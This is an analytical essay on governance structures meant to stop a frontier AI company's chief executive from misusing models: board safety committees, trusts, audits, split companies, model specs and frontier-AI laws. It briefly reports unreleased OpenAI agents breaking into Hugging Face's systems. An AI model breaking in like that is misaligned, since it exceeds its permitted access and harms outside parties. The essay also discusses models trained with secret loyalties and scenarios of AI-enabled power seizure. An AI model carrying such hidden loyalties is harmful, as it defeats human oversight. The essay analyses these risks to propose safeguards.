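This is only weak evidence about boards in general. The directors used the most disruptive power they had and explained little, which forced the staff to choose between them and Altman. Delaying one model would not force that choice. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law article that opens with the episode, proposes requiring AI startups to set up a board committee on security and safety.

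A similar dispute might end differently once AI does most of a company's research, because employees' threats to leave would matter less. That would help a board that wanted to dismiss a chief executive, and also a chief executive whose employees objected to an improper order.

### The committee that can now block a release

OpenAI's board committee on safety gained firmer powers when the company restructured in October 2025. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan. Under the terms Delaware obtained, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

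The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board includes the committee, appoints and can remove the directors of the business. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend the business's board meetings as an observer.

Kolter testified in a lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had delayed other models too. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain. The public does not know which models were delayed or what worried the committee, but the testimony is better evidence of a working check than the written rules are.

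Altman cannot dismiss the committee by himself, so it passes the test more clearly than the Safety Advisory Group does. The Foundation's board is still a common superior, since it has authority over both the committee and the directors who supervise Altman. But a majority of the board must agree to use that authority, while a chief executive can overrule an adviser without anyone else's agreement.

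That board is not very independent of the business. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors at the time of the restructuring, including Altman, and all except Kolter were also to serve on the board of the business. In July 2026 two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain pointed out that both men's companies are significant OpenAI customers.

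The Foundation also has financial ties to the business. The business must supply the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge, yet Not For Private Gain found no public sign that any of the Foundation's staff work on oversight. The Foundation owned 26 percent of the business after the restructuring, and by September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion. Blocking a profitable release could therefore cost the Foundation a lot of money, although the committee's legal duty is to the mission.

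However, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Delaware terms required that, by late October, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano would meet that requirement by staying off the other board.

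The voting rule of such a committee can matter as much as its membership. Suppose the invented company has a safety committee of five directors whom the chief executive cannot replace. Each independently objects to an improper release with probability 0.3, like the officers in the invented country, and to a harmless one with probability 0.05.

| Objections needed to block a release | Chance of blocking an improper release | Chance of blocking a harmless release |
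|---|---|---|
| One | 83 percent | 23 percent |
| Two | 47 percent | 2 percent |
| Three (a majority) | 16 percent | 0.1 percent |

Under majority rule, the committee does worse than one officer who refuses with probability 0.3 and keeps the post, but better than the two replaceable officers, who stopped an improper order only about 6 percent of the time. Letting any two directors block a release would stop nearly half of the improper ones with little added delay. Real directors, like the officers, would probably tend to agree with one another, which would narrow the differences between the rules. OpenAI has not published the board resolution that sets out its committee's authority.

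A power to block releases can also come too late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had not been released. About 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible. In late June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test the agents were running, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The committee's mandate covers development as well as deployment, but outsiders do not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

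### A trust that appoints directors

Another design lets outsiders choose board members. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to choose a growing share of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors, so the chief executive can neither appoint nor dismiss them.

A trust of this kind makes it hard for a chief executive to fill the board with allies. Because the trustees do not normally review individual models, the trust barely slows the company, but it also does little to prevent a single improper release. Trustees who dislike a decision can replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive, but this could take months.

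One weakness of the Trust is that its trustees pick their own successors and so answer to hardly anyone. Anthropic therefore let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. This protects the company from bad trustees, but it also lets investors who want faster releases weaken the Trust if enough of them agree.

The OpenAI Foundation has a similar role at OpenAI, and a share listing could test its position. Dina reported that OpenAI might go public in 2027. Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that, after going public, the Foundation would keep its power over directors and the safety committee would keep its contractual rights.

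### Auditors who can see the training records

Directors and trustees depend on what managers tell them, which auditors could check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that outside auditors should see the internals of models, how a company trains them, how it allocates computing power, and its governance records. Auditors would also interview staff and examine models that the company uses only internally. Lamerton and Roger had much more success finding secret loyalties by checking training data than by questioning finished models, so access to training records is important.

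Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier AI. They set the next level, which relies less on the company's own statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out that a company had deceived them about something important. A chief executive who had tampered with a model would be trying to deceive them in this way, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

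Deciding who pays the auditor is also difficult. If the company hires the auditor, its chief executive may be able to replace a strict one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for research into other ways to pay auditors, and for an independent body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

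A company can also employ its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a team could report directly to the board. The team could check whether the company's rules on releases, and on who may override them, work in practice. Sensitive material would not have to leave the company, but outsiders might not trust the results. The paper therefore favors a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The test would require the board to appoint the chief auditor and set their pay, because an auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss is still the chief executive's subordinate.

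An audit by outside specialists can still depend heavily on what the company tells them. When METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it worked mainly from the company's answers about its assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between annual audits. Auditing every few months would catch more, but would take safety staff away from other work. A limited review of an urgent problem takes six to eight weeks, which is too slow to stop a release planned for next week.

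An auditor cannot block anything unless someone else makes a favorable report a condition of going ahead. A board, an insurer or a large customer could set that condition. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments should require audits when they buy AI systems.

### Separate companies for training and deployment

The most complete separation would put training and deployment in companies with different owners. One company would train and license models, and the other would run them for customers. Neither chief executive could dismiss or overrule the other, and the deployer could refuse a model it did not trust. Forethought, the research group that published *AI-enabled coups*, recommends "vertical disintegration", in which different companies handle different stages of the work.

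If one company trained the model and another deployed it, the head of the training company could not put an altered model into wide public use alone. As with a split inside one company, that person could still use the model for the training company's own research, and without access to the training data, the deployer could miss a secret loyalty in the model.

Each company could blame the other for a failure. The two would also have to negotiate changes that one manager can order today, and the company that trains the models would learn less from how people use them.

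A merger would openly undo the separation, but a large investor in both companies might have nearly the same effect without any announcement. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and it owned about 27 percent of OpenAI's business after the restructuring. In November 2023, its job offers helped OpenAI's chief executive prevail over his board. A deployer that depends on one supplier for its best product may also be reluctant to refuse anything the supplier sends.

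### Published rules for how models behave

AI companies can publish a "model spec", a document that describes how their models should behave, and then train the models to follow it. If the training works, a chief executive cannot get around the rules by replacing people. Forethought's recommended rules include obeying the law and refusing to help anyone evade a company's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Models should also not help executives undermine oversight by the company's board or shareholders.

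The person who writes or interprets the spec then has a great deal of power. Forethought considered three ways to handle unclear cases and found a danger in each:

- Models could follow what the authors of the spec intended, but the authors might have intentions that nobody else can find in the text.
- Models could defer to a committee, but the committee could then use them to seize power itself.
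- Models could judge the text for themselves, but someone might find a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

Forethought's most confident advice is to test both the rules and the models in advance on an enormous number of odd cases. This testing would delay releases, and overly cautious rules would make models less useful.

Publishing a spec also doesn't prove how the company trained the model. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that a third party, rather than the company, would have to verify compliance with a legal duty to train models to obey the law. This design therefore depends on auditors, who have difficulty detecting deliberate deception.

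Besides rules for models, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend two other groups of safeguards. One consists of technical measures that should hold even against the most senior executives. Several people would review all the code used in development, and different human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that people could tell if someone later altered the model.

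The remaining group of measures spreads information and power. Companies would tell employees, independent experts and legislators from every major party what their models can do and who is using them. They would protect whistleblowers, give independent boards real authority, and share access to powerful models with trusted outsiders.

The short version of *AI-enabled coups* acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It predicts that the lasting ones will be those that no side can remove alone, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service.

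### What the law adds

Most of the new laws on frontier AI make companies publish or report information, and few let an official stop a release. The table lists the main duties in four jurisdictions.

| Law | What developers must do | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Penalize a company that breaks its own framework |
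| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | Require the audit |
| European Union's AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, keep technical documents for officials | Evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

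The Paypers, a trade publication, described the New York and California duties in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits in July, and The Next Web reported the European Commission's new powers in August. CIO Dive summarized the California and European duties.

The California law turns some of a company's promises into legal duties, but the company writes the promises. Not For Private Gain called OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* a "watered-down version" of its older *Preparedness Framework*. The newer document, which OpenAI could face penalties for breaking, says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. When it published that document, however, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation, with practices that go beyond the law. If a company can be penalized only for breaking the narrower promises, it has a reason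 to keep them narrow.

The Illinois audits will let outsiders regularly inspect the largest developers, and a chief executive cannot lawfully refuse an audit. How well the audits restrain a chief executive will depend on how much the auditors may see and who chooses them. An auditor's report could also give a board or a prosecutor a reason to act.

Of the authorities in the table, only the European Commission can keep a model off a market. It passes the test because no chief executive can appoint, dismiss or pay its members. But a company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it elsewhere, or never release it. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the law's research exemption also covers tests on unreleased models. If they are right, the Commission's power covers deployment much better than training.

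### The case against moving control to the state

A national regulator that could bar releases would be harder for a chief executive to evade than a board committee. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions that evaluate models before deployment, but the power to evaluate a model does not include the power to block its release. Approval would take time, and the regulator would need experts whom the companies also want to hire. Regulators who hope for jobs in the industry, or who depend on companies for information, may become lenient.

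A government could also acquire a financial interest in the releases it regulates. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5 percent stake, according to Not For Private Gain.

Moving the training and use of AI into the government would create a more serious problem. In the United States, a government AI project could end up under the President, who already has authority over the military services and the combatant commands. One person would then be the common superior of the people who train the models, the people who use them and the armed forces.

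Forethought describes a scenario in which a head of state, citing national security, puts all frontier AI development under a new agency and gains sole access to a vast AI workforce. He uses it to win elections, watch the population and take opponents to court. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power to justify emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature. A single project would also have no rival of similar strength to check its models for secret loyalties. Forethought therefore advises against centralizing development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

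There is also a case for state control, because a government has a legislature and courts that can restrain its leader, while a company has only a board and whatever the law imposes. Existing law may act too slowly against a company that pulls far ahead. Forethought notes that complex antitrust lawsuits often take years, that a monopoly can be legal in the United States, and that a chief executive could hide economic power in subsidiaries or companies owned by allies.

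Both dangers are smaller if the state can stop a model but cannot train or run it. A regulator with only a veto can delay a useful product or favor one company over another, but it cannot deploy an altered model. Forethought suggests contracts that let the company and the government each veto especially dangerous projects, so that neither could go ahead alone.

A chief executive and a head of state working together could still defeat this arrangement, since one controls the models and the other may be able to dismiss the regulator. Stopping them would require an institution that neither can remove, such as a court, a legislature that controls the regulator's budget, or an authority in another country. For an American company and an American President, the European Commission is one such authority, although its power covers only the European market.
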